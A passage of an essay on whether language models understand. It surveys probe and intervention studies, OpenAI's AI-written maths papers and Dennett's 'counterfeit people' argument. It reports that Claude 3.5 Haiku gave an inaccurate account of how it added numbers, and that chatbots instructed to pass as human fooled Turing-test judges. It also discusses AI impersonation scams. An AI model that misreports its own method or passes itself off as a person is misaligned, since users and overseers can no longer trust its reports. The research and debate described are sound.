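Wu and colleagues' results for base 8 show that a model can fail to use an ability it has. GPT-4 got 60.2% of the sums right when asked to think step by step, 82.3% when not asked to, and 97.3% after being shown one worked example. One example can hardly have taught it how to add in base 8, so it already had most of the ability. In base 9, one example raised the score only from 38.6% to 48.1%, and sixteen raised it to 88.4%, still below the 99.9% it scored in base 10. Here the model may have learned part of the method from the examples.

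Failing one version of a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. But the failure does count against comprehension if flexible use is one sign of it. A student who can apply a rule only after seeing sixteen examples understands it less well than one who needs only the rule.

### Loops

Like the escapes of the Peckhams' wasp, GPT-4's improvement in base 9 was temporary, because it depended on examples that a new conversation would not contain.

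The closest equivalent to Fabre's forty trips would be an AI agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) that keeps repeating a failed action. For example, an agent might try to open a file, get an error because the file name is misspelled, and send exactly the same command again. Repeating an action is sometimes reasonable, because a second attempt may work if the error came from a busy server, just as a second look into the burrow may reveal an intruder.

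An experimenter could tell a sensible precaution from a loop by varying the cause of the error and counting how often the agent repeats its command. An agent that follows the goal would try again when the server was busy and correct the name when the name was wrong. An agent that repeated its command equally often in both cases would be sphexish, even if it had explained the error message well.

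## What do a model's internal workings show about understanding?

The behaviour of an agent stuck in a loop shows that its explanation of the error didn't control the action, but it doesn't show what did. Researchers can investigate further with a language model. They can record every number the model computes, rerun the same input and change any of the numbers partway through the computation, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

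### Reading the activity and changing it

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which a series of layers then changes. To find out whether the activations contain some fact, such as which pieces are on a chessboard, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to work out the fact from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new examples, and does much better than it would on an untrained network, the activations contain the information.

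A probe may find information in a model's activity that the model doesn't use. The noise of a car's engine carries information about the car's speed, but muffling the noise wouldn't slow the car. So researchers also alter the part of the activity that the probe reads, let the model finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes to match.

### A board that nobody described

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change several squares, and a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

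In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with no rules or picture of a board. Its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

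The simplest probes, which only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more flexible probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, against about 26% on an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later reported that the simple probes had been trained with the wrong labels. The network recorded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, and a simple probe could read the board when it used those labels. A probe may therefore fail because researchers made a wrong assumption about how the network stores information.

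Li and colleagues then changed the activations so that the probe's output changed for one disc, and let the network continue. Its predictions fitted the new position, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 if the predictions hadn't changed. They would still have fitted the old position if the board representation had played no part in them. The intervention worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. Millière and Buckner take these interventions as confirmation that the board representation causes the predictions, which a probe alone couldn't establish.

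A network that only predicts sequences can build a model of the thing the sequences are about, and use it. This counts against Bender and Koller's strongest claim, that form alone can never lead to anything beyond form, unless they can explain why a board the network never saw counts as form. The result is narrow evidence of comprehension, because the network tracked the position and applied the rules for legal moves but had no practice at winning.

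### Adding by two routes at once

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that imitates it using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested their findings by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

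One of their examples was 36 + 59. The schoolbook method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The model took two other routes at the same time:

- A rough route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gave a sum near 92.
- An exact route combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and gave a sum that ends in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. Neither route carries a 1.

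When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process that adjusted its parameters until the answers came out right. If so, its explanation need not match its method.

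The schoolbook account justifies the answer well, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but it misdescribes what the model did, which is what the question asked. People make the same mistake, as when someone who knows 7 × 8 by heart says she worked it out. Still, the result weakens any argument that a model understands a method because it can describe one.

The calculation is more general than a memorised answer. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995, although the citation doesn't look like a sum. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. On Dennett's view, using one procedure across such different tasks is part of understanding it, whether or not the model can describe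 it.

Other models also use methods that schools don't teach. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a spiral and add them by rotating it, much as a clock's hour hand moves from six to two when eight hours pass. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes an addition module that does several smaller calculations in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders when the total is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which together help determine the answer.

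These methods may explain some of the failures on altered tasks. For example, a stored rule that 5 + 7 ends in 2 is wrong in base 9. This may be part of why GPT-4 did badly in base 9, but that is a guess, because these studies looked at other models.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. The replacement model also copies the original imperfectly, so the interventions on the original are stronger evidence than the diagrams.

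### Good directions from an impossible map

A legal next move is weaker evidence of an inner model than it looks. In one hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that always treats every column as a legal move will be right in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue for stricter tests, which they tried on networks trained to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections. Each training example was a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "east, north". They trained one network on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes across slightly distorted versions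 of the map, and a third on random wandering.

All three networks gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Probes could also read the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. Judged by the kind of evidence the first Othello study had before its interventions, the networks seemed to have learned the map.

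Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner with the same destination, the same continuations are open to it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 on this test and the random-wandering network 0.50. The team also drew the map that each network's directions implied, and found streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because adding random errors to correct directions at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

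As a practical test, the researchers checked how the network handled detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced its choice with a random legal one and let it continue from there. The table shows how often it still produced a valid route.

| Network trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
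| Shortest routes, distorted maps | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Someone who knew the map would find a new way after every detour. The first two networks failed outside their niche, the corners that lie on efficient routes. The third did better than the first, but it had more parameters as well as a far larger variety of training routes. But size can't be the main reason for the difference, because the second network was as large as the third and did worst of all.

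The third network's map was also incoherent, yet the network handled most detours well. An incoherent inner model can therefore support flexible behaviour over a wide range, and we can't tell from the incoherence alone exactly where that behaviour will break down.

The team ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well, and made near-perfect moves after detours. Another was trained on championship games, which are better played but cover fewer kinds of position. It had passed the older tests, but it usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves on it.

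### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton explained the orbit with a law that also applies to other problems: the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict a planet's position, as Kepler could, also learns something like Newton's law.

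Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They then trained it a little more on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. The idea is that a learner's guesses from a few examples show what it already assumes. Someone who had worked out Newton's law of gravity would need only a few forces to fill in the rest.

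The network was given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the others were poor. In a larger test, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of predictions. They applied it to five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, not on distance. The program found Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and speeds.

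A light planet follows the same path whatever its mass, so its positions alone aren't enough to determine the force on it. The researchers therefore gave the network two true forces from each orbit they tested, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

Vafa and colleagues chose not to read the activations, because a probe can find information that plays no part in how a network approaches a new task. This is a strength, but it leaves open whether the network computes distances that the extra training failed to use. An intervention like the one on the Othello board could test that.

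The team also trained new Othello networks, which almost never chose an illegal move, and found that they didn't rely consistently on the board when learning new tasks. When a network reconstructed the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced still implied exactly the right set of legal moves, so it had learned enough of the board for the task it was trained on. That training still helped one network learn to identify which colour had more discs, with 95.6% accuracy compared with 75.4% for the same design trained from scratch.

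These networks processed only positions or moves, whereas a chatbot's training text contains Newton's law many times. In a small test, the team gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five systems and ten force values for each system, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. A physics student might also fail to recognise the forces, and the study has no human scores for comparison. The result suggests that a model can state a law and fail to recognise a case of it, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens, or about the models of late 2026.

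### Grades of understanding

The network that tracked a board and the one that failed to learn gravity differ in their degree of understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) proposes a scale based on what researchers find inside a model. At the lowest grade, called conceptual understanding, a model has a feature that links the different forms in which one thing appears. At the next, it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes in the world. At the highest, called principled understanding, a compact procedure replaces a list of memorised facts.

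On this scale, the network trained on random Othello games reaches the middle grade, because it updates its internal representation of the board after every move. The orbit network shows no sign of the highest grade in physics, because a network at that grade would have used one law instead of many formulas. Claude's addition is harder to place, because its "6 plus 9" feature works across many subjects, as a principle would, but amounts to one entry in a memorised table.

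One answer can also come from several grades at once. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. So whether the model reasons or remembers may have no single answer, even for one sentence.

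The scale is useful because it gives researchers something specific to look for, and they can be wrong about whether it is there. But using the scale requires finding the mechanism, which researchers can do reliably in a small Othello network but only sometimes in a commercial model.

### Activity that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported evidence about which parts of its own activity a model can report. Their work draws on a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. We don't notice most of what our brains do, such as adjusting our posture. According to the theory, a small part of the brain's activity enters a "global workspace", where it becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other uses.

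Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has something that works in a similar way. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a pattern of activity affects the model's later words, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The tool picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model also reasons with these patterns and uses them flexibly, while most of its processing happens outside them.

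A model's explanation is better evidence of comprehension if it draws on the same activity that produced the answer. The workspace result suggests that this can happen. It may not have happened with 36 + 59, where the two routes may have run outside the part the model can report, leaving it to fill the gap with a textbook account. This is a guess, because the addition study came before the workspace study and used a different method.

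Anthropic was studying its own model, but it invited outside experts to comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) based their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, on several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions. They were therefore well informed, but less independent than a team repeating the work from scratch would be. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

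### Proofs that nobody has followed

Research mathematics is the hardest case for the view that language models only have competence. Unlike test problems such as FrontierMath's, open problems have no known answers that a model could have memorised. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, that claim results on 372 open problems or groups of them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly one in eleven.

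One manuscript claims that none of the important zeros of a certain function has a real part above 7/8. This is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which says that they all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." The Fields Medal is one of the highest honours in mathematics.

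Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already retracted or amended several papers. One mathematician found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reported that researchers also found results that others had already proved, as well as nonsensical explanations. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

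About 300 of the results come with a proof that a computer can check. A program called Lean goes through each proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Like Turing's clerks, it doesn't need to know what the proof is about. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion almost certainly follows, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. People have to check the remaining proofs themselves, which is slow for hundreds of papers and even slower if experts can't follow them.

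A proof can be correct without giving much insight. For example, adding up the odd numbers from 1 gives the totals 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which are all squares. One proof goes step by step. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². Each step is right, but a reader may still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. A drawing shows the connection. Turning a four-by-four square of dots into a five-by-five one takes a border along two sides, which has 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 dots, the next odd number. Somebody who has seen the border knows why the totals are squares and can try the same idea on other shapes.

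Mathematicians want proofs partly because ideas like the border help with the next problem. Some told reporters that they can't easily build on OpenAI's results without knowing how the model reached them. Before the release, more than two dozen Fields medallists had signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. These complaints are about human understanding, so they would apply even if the model understood everything it wrote. People can safely use a theorem that Lean accepts even if nobody can follow its proof, much as they could use the Breton boats without knowing why they worked.

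Whether the model understands is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. Blind trial and error couldn't find a long proof, because the number of possible proofs grows too fast with length. Something in the model must favour promising steps, and extending what is known to a new case is one of the abilities Dennett counted as comprehension. But formal proofs are quick to check, so a model can get a lot of practice, which may make it far better at finding proofs than at the other abilities involved in understanding them.

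The unreadable papers show that the model explains poorly, and explaining is another of those abilities. They don't show that it lacks the idea behind a proof, since human mathematicians also write badly and, as Sliwa points out, a person can understand more than she can explain. A clear paper wouldn't settle the matter either, because the addition study shows that a clear explanation needn't describe what the model did. When the Information Age writer asked ChatGPT about the results, it called at least one of them "a serious hallucination". This is poor evidence against the proof, since ChatGPT was running on a different model that might be mistaken.

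In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the proof is weaker evidence that the model can find its own approach to a new problem.

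Altering the theorems would test understanding better than reading the papers. A mathematician could take a result that the model has proved, remove an assumption so that the statement becomes false, and ask for a proof again. A system that understood the argument should refuse and point to the step that no longer works, whereas one that followed familiar patterns might produce a confident but invalid proof. Researchers could then look inside the model for activity that corresponds to the missing assumption, change that activity, and see whether the model's answer changes. Outsiders can't run either test yet, because OpenAI hasn't released the model, its name or the prompts it used.

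## Why did Dennett call chatbots counterfeit people?

A chatbot that passes as human can do harm whether or not it understands anything. In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dennett published an essay in The Atlantic, "The Problem With Counterfeit People". He wrote that AI now let anyone make fake people who could pass for real ones online, and called these fakes "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

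Alarm was out of character for Dennett, as the philosopher Eric Schliesser, a former student who had read a draft, remarked in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023). Dennett had a sunny disposition, and many of the AI researchers he was now attacking admired him.

### The case in the Atlantic essay

The essay makes many claims in a short space, and a critic on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions found it "far from easy" to say what the argument was. It can be set out like this:

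1. Societies have long treated forging money as a very serious crime, because it undermines the trust they depend on.
2. We also depend on trusting that the people we deal with are people.
3. AI lets anybody make fakes that pass for people online.
4. We can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person.
5. So whoever controls the fakes can hold our attention, play on our fears and talk us into policies that make us easier still to manipulate.
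6. Democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, and people who have been manipulated in this way can't give it.
7. So the law should forbid both making counterfeit people and passing them along.

Step 4 relies on the intentional stance, which Dennett had usually presented as a useful strategy for prediction. In this argument it is closer to a reflex, and he thought even experts find it almost impossible to resist.

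Dennett expected counterfeit people to damage trust even if we learned to spot them, as counterfeit money can. A shopkeeper who has accepted two forged fifties may refuse all fifties, including good ones. One of Schliesser's readers imagined a program that finds every grandmother with a grandchild at college, phones her in the grandchild's name and asks for $100 for textbooks. Many grandmothers lose $100, and afterwards none of them trusts a phone call, even from a real grandchild.

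Schliesser doubted that forgery had ever done society so much harm. He thought it mainly hurt the ruler, who needed to control the currency in which he collected taxes and paid salaries. Forged money sometimes helped trade when gold and silver were scarce, and the death penalty for forgery disappeared as power passed from monarchs to parliaments. If he is right, the harsh punishments are poor evidence for step 1. But another reader, Tim Worstall, distinguished two kinds of forgery. A coin made of cheap metal cheats whoever accepts it, whereas a coin of good gold struck without permission cheats only the king, who loses his fee for minting it. The fake grandchild is like the cheap coin, so Dennett's comparison still holds for the cases that worried him most.

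Schliesser also rejected step 6. He thought that informed consent was probably an impossible ideal in a large society, and that parties, the press, interest groups and academics make up for much of what voters don't know. He added that powerful people were already controlling the public's attention a century ago. This is a fair correction, but the danger remains because those institutions also depend on testimony. A newspaper is less useful to its readers if its editors can't tell whether the residents who write to it exist.

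Dennett also modelled his technical remedy on the protection of money. Most of the world's banknotes carry a pattern called the EURion constellation, which many photocopiers detect and will not copy. He wanted computer scientists to put similar marks in the output of AI systems, and manufacturers of phones, computers and televisions to install software that warns users when it detects one. Anybody who disabled the marks, or passed along material without them, would face "horrific penalties". AI companies would be strictly liable for any misuse of their products, and of the products of their products, so nobody would have to prove negligence or bad intent. He wanted the consequences to be heavy enough to keep executives careful.

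Schliesser noted that strict liability is already common in product law. He was more worried that fear of deception would push governments towards a surveillance society in which everybody must keep proving they are human. He thought there was time to draft careful laws, because we already have passwords, identity cards and two-factor verification, and politicians still vote in person.

In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), Dennett said there was very little time, because these weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. Software copies itself accurately and changes fast, and anything that does both will evolve. Darwin observed that the key to domesticating a species is controlling its reproduction. Farmers decide which pigs breed, but rats have adapted to living with us without anyone controlling their breeding. Dennett believed some software had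 already escaped this kind of control.

The claim is easier to accept for messages than for AI models. If one version of a fake appeal gets more replies than another, the sender will reuse it with small changes, and after enough rounds the appeal may be very persuasive although nobody knows why it works. That would be the kind of competence without comprehension that natural selection produces. A large model needs expensive computers and people willing to run it, so its reproduction is easier to control.

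### Clueless machines

The essay's case against counterfeit people rests on the intentional stance, not on competence without comprehension, which Dennett didn't bring up in the Tufts interview either. He had connected that idea to machines earlier, when he was worried about people trusting them too much.

Dennett's (2015) Edge essay *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* made fun of the idea that AI will surpass its creators and take over the world. He thought the idea resembled an urban legend, with just enough scientific plausibility and a punch line that makes people shudder. The real danger, he wrote, was that "basically clueless" machines would be "ceded authority far beyond their competence". Users would be tempted to ask more of the machines than their designers intended, and to trust the results when they shouldn't. Users would also lose their own skills. He thought people had become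 so dependent on the internet that a crash could destroy society within days.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that is very good at finding broken wrists on X-rays. The staff come to rely on it, and somebody suggests letting it decide which patients can go home. Because the program is competent at one task, the staff have assumed that it understands the rest, but it doesn't know what a patient is.

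In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (Philosophy Break discusses its last chapter), Dennett feared that people would overestimate how much their newest thinking tools comprehend, and so give them authority too soon. This fear is the clearest link between the slogan "competence without comprehension" and his warnings about AI.

Two years later, Dennett (2019) argued in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* that engineers should instead build something like an oracle, with no conscience, no fear of death and no loves or hates to distract it. The essay appeared in Wired and as a chapter of the book *Possible Minds*. He accepted that conscious AI is possible in principle but thought it undesirable, because the world already has plenty of conscious agents, and tools have no rights or feelings to worry about. The AI of the time could not respond to reasons that somebody gave it, so he didn't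 consider it an agent. He thought its chief danger was that people might mistake it for the stronger, conscious kind.

Dennett said in the Big Think video *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?* that "we're much better off with tools than with colleagues." He thought ulterior motives or a drive to compete would not make a machine any more competent. He was still worried about artificial colleagues in June 2023, according to the description of Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast interview *Could AI Counterfeit People Destroy Civilization?*

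In 2015 Dennett feared that people would rely on machines that don't deserve it, and in 2023 that they would stop relying on one another. Both harms start when people take a machine's performance as a sign of a mind like ours. He admitted to Tufts Now that he had not anticipated large language models, which are especially good at conversation, the performance people find most convincing.

### A machine that answered in his name

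By then Dennett had already helped researchers imitate him. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, tested whether people could tell his answers from a machine's. Dennett gave them his digital works, and in March 2022 they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 articles. They called the result DigiDan.

The team asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, and he wrote answers of 40 to 122 words. They then collected four answers to each question from DigiDan. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select answers for quality. Participants saw each question with all five answers in random order and had to pick the human one, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

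| Group | People | Background | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 68% had read over 1,000 pages of his work | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 45% had a PhD in philosophy | 48% |
| Paid online participants | 98 | 83% had not heard of him | 24% |

The team had predicted that the experts would be right at least 80% of the time. The experts were right about half the time, and their lead over the blog readers was small enough to be due to chance. The online participants, who were asked to pick the answer by "the actual human philosopher", did not do significantly better than guessing.

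The experts would have scored higher if they had compared Dennett's answer with only one of the machine's, because the machine had four chances to produce a tempting answer. Suppose an expert is *w* times as likely to choose Dennett's answer as any one of the machine's. Then *w*/(*w* + 4) = 0.51, so *w* is about 4.2. With only one machine answer, the same expert would be right about 4.2/5.2 of the time, or 81%. The team didn't test the two-answer format, and the estimate assumes that the machine's answers were equally tempting.

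Dennett's answers to two questions gave the experts an accidental clue. He called the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry", while DigiDan normally used their surnames. The experts scored 80% and 76% on those questions but averaged only 44% on the other eight.

The team searched the training text for any run of six or more words from DigiDan's answers and found 21 matches, mostly stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question", so DigiDan wasn't simply quoting. But it could be badly wrong about what Dennett thought. One answer suggested that a dog can't be treated badly any more than a stone can, then went on to say that a dog can. The experts gave this answer one of the two lowest ratings in the study.

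The experts did worst where Dennett's own view was least clear. One question was whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs. Dennett replied that our smart machines don't have beliefs, because they aren't autonomous agents and can't act on beliefs, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts chose this answer, the number expected from guessing. Eleven chose one of DigiDan's answers, that some robots already have beliefs, which sounded more like Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Dennett later told the team he wished he had added a sentence, because he did think that chess computers are very limited agents with beliefs about where the pieces are.

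The team stressed that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge can question the machine at length. They assumed that the experts would have caught DigiDan in a proper conversation, partly because it could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. But most readers of an email or a post can't question its author, so the experiment is good evidence for Dennett's claim that fakes can pass online, at least when they are short. It also shows that his later term, "counterfeit people", fits only some uses of a model. Participants knew that a program had written four of the five answers, so nobody was trying to deceive them. The team added, citing a 2022 interview with Dennett, that presenting such text as a real person's words would arguably be counterfeiting.

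### If it behaves like a mind, what makes it a fake?

Dennett's own views seem to make it hard for him to call anything a counterfeit person. He thought that anything whose behavior we can reliably predict with the intentional stance has beliefs. He also rejected the idea of a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no consciousness, because he thought there would be nothing for it to lack. If a perfect imitation of a mind is a mind, a chatbot that can pass for a person should be getting close to being one.

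Readers raised this at once in the comments on *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. One wondered what Dennett would say to someone who had read his work and found it useful to treat counterfeit people as real. Another complained that Dennett had used the same test for forty years and now owed everyone a way to tell real intentional systems from counterfeit ones.

A third replied that Dennett was worried about counterfeit people, not counterfeit intentional systems, and had never equated persons with intentional systems. Schliesser made the same point from Dennett's 1971 article on intentional systems. Persons are intentional systems, but not everything true of persons is true of every intentional system. A chess program may "know" where its queen is, but nobody wrongs it by switching it off. Being a person is a moral or legal status, which a chatbot could lack even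 if it had some beliefs.

This removes the contradiction but leaves open what a person has that a chatbot doesn't. Dennett's writings suggest that part of the answer is the ability to respond to reasons. In 2019 he argued that the AI of the time was not an agent because it lacked this ability. In the DigiDan experiment, his own answer on free will was that we have it because we can ask for reasons and consider whether they persuade us. But responding to reasons is a competence, and on his view of the mind a machine could acquire it.

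The money comparison makes the difficulty worse. A forged banknote is a forgery because of where it came from, even if it matches a real note atom for atom. Dennett couldn't say the same about minds, because he thought that whether something is a mind depends on what it can do. Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* quotes Anthropic's Claude 2, which was given Dennett's arguments and accused him of judging people real or fake by their source. The author allowed that a chatbot might be motivated to argue for its own personhood, and after corresponding with Dennett concluded that his position was subtler, because it left room for conscious beings that are not persons. The comparison with money therefore supports what Dennett said about harm, but it doesn't explain what a counterfeit person lacks.

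### A poor copy or a false claim?

One answer is that the chatbots of 2023 were counterfeit because they were imperfect imitations. A Daily Nous commenter found it "kind of helpful" to take the intentional stance towards ChatGPT, but said the stance stopped working fairly soon. DigiDan shows how this happens. One of its answers was that some robots already had beliefs. Another was that building such a robot would be very difficult and that it didn't know of anybody working on it. Someone who took the first answer as DigiDan's belief would have mispredicted the second. Dennett's argument against zombies doesn't apply to a system like this, because it concerns a perfect copy, and DigiDan was hard to tell from Dennett only within a single paragraph.

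This answer explains why Dennett could use the word in 2023, but it is a poor basis for a law. The word "counterfeit" would apply less and less as chatbots improved, and eventually not to the best ones at all. The danger would not shrink at the same rate, because a more consistent imitation of somebody's grandchild is more useful to a thief.

The other answer is that the wrong lies in the deception. On this view, a chatbot becomes a counterfeit person when it, or whoever runs it, passes it off as a human being. Even a machine that understood everything it said could be a counterfeit, just as an impostor with a stolen passport is fully a person but not the one he claims to be. This fits Dennett's remedies much better. A warning mark corrects a false impression of what the machine is without affecting its mind, and his law was also meant to catch people who pass the fakes along.

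It also answers the commenter who thought it might be useful to treat the fakes as real. Another Daily Nous reader replied that certain people benefit when we do, and that this is the danger. The intentional stance is a method of prediction. If the grandmother takes the caller for her grandson, she will wrongly predict that he'll spend the money on textbooks and thank her when he visits. She would predict the calls much better by treating the caller as something that wants her money. She may be right to see purposes behind the voice, but they aren't the ones it presents to her.

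Deception doesn't account for everything in Dennett's essay. If a developer labels a chatbot clearly and nobody misuses it, it is hard to see why making it should be a crime, so the ban on "creation" needs to be narrower than Dennett's wording. A label also would not prevent all the harm he described, since a labeled chatbot can still hold people's attention and play on their fears. Nor would users learn from a label how much the machine understands. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who knew that the company's LaMDA model was a program, said he had become convinced that it was sentient after discussing philosophy with it. Dennett had warned about overestimating what machines understand before chatbots became popular.

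Schliesser mentions a more radical alternative, to treat every intentional system as a person and rebuild political and social life accordingly. He suspects that some transhumanists are betting on this. Dennett preferred not to build machines that would raise the question of whether to treat them as people.

### The last interview

Dennett spoke to the journalist Gus Carter shortly before he died in April 2024. In The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), he answered "Yawn!" to the idea that a conscious AI might take over the world and enslave us. He was worried that people now spend much of their lives in a digital environment that evolution has not prepared them for.

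Dennett told Carter during their call that Carter might be talking to a deepfake instead of him, and that this was already a practical possibility. Without new rules and laws, he said, people would lose the capacity to trust one another, and that could be the end of civilisation. The example fits the explanation that he called chatbots counterfeit people because they deceive, since a fake Dennett would have deceived Carter however well it understood philosophy. Carter knew Dennett's face and voice from watching him on YouTube as a teenager, but a deepfake would copy both.

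## Have evidence and law followed Dennett's warning?

When Dennett wrote his Atlantic essay, he had little experimental evidence that a machine could pass for a person in a live exchange. DigiDan had misled readers only one paragraph at a time. Researchers have since tested whether chatbots can pass as human in conversation, change people's minds and make people attached to them. Lawmakers have also acted, but mostly by requiring companies to disclose that users are talking to a chatbot.

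### Passing for a person

In Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. A judge guessing at random would choose the machine half the time.

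| Machine | Instructions it received | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a particular character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Play a particular character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Convince the judge that you are human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Convince the judge that you are human | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | None (it follows fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Convince the judge that you are human | 21% |

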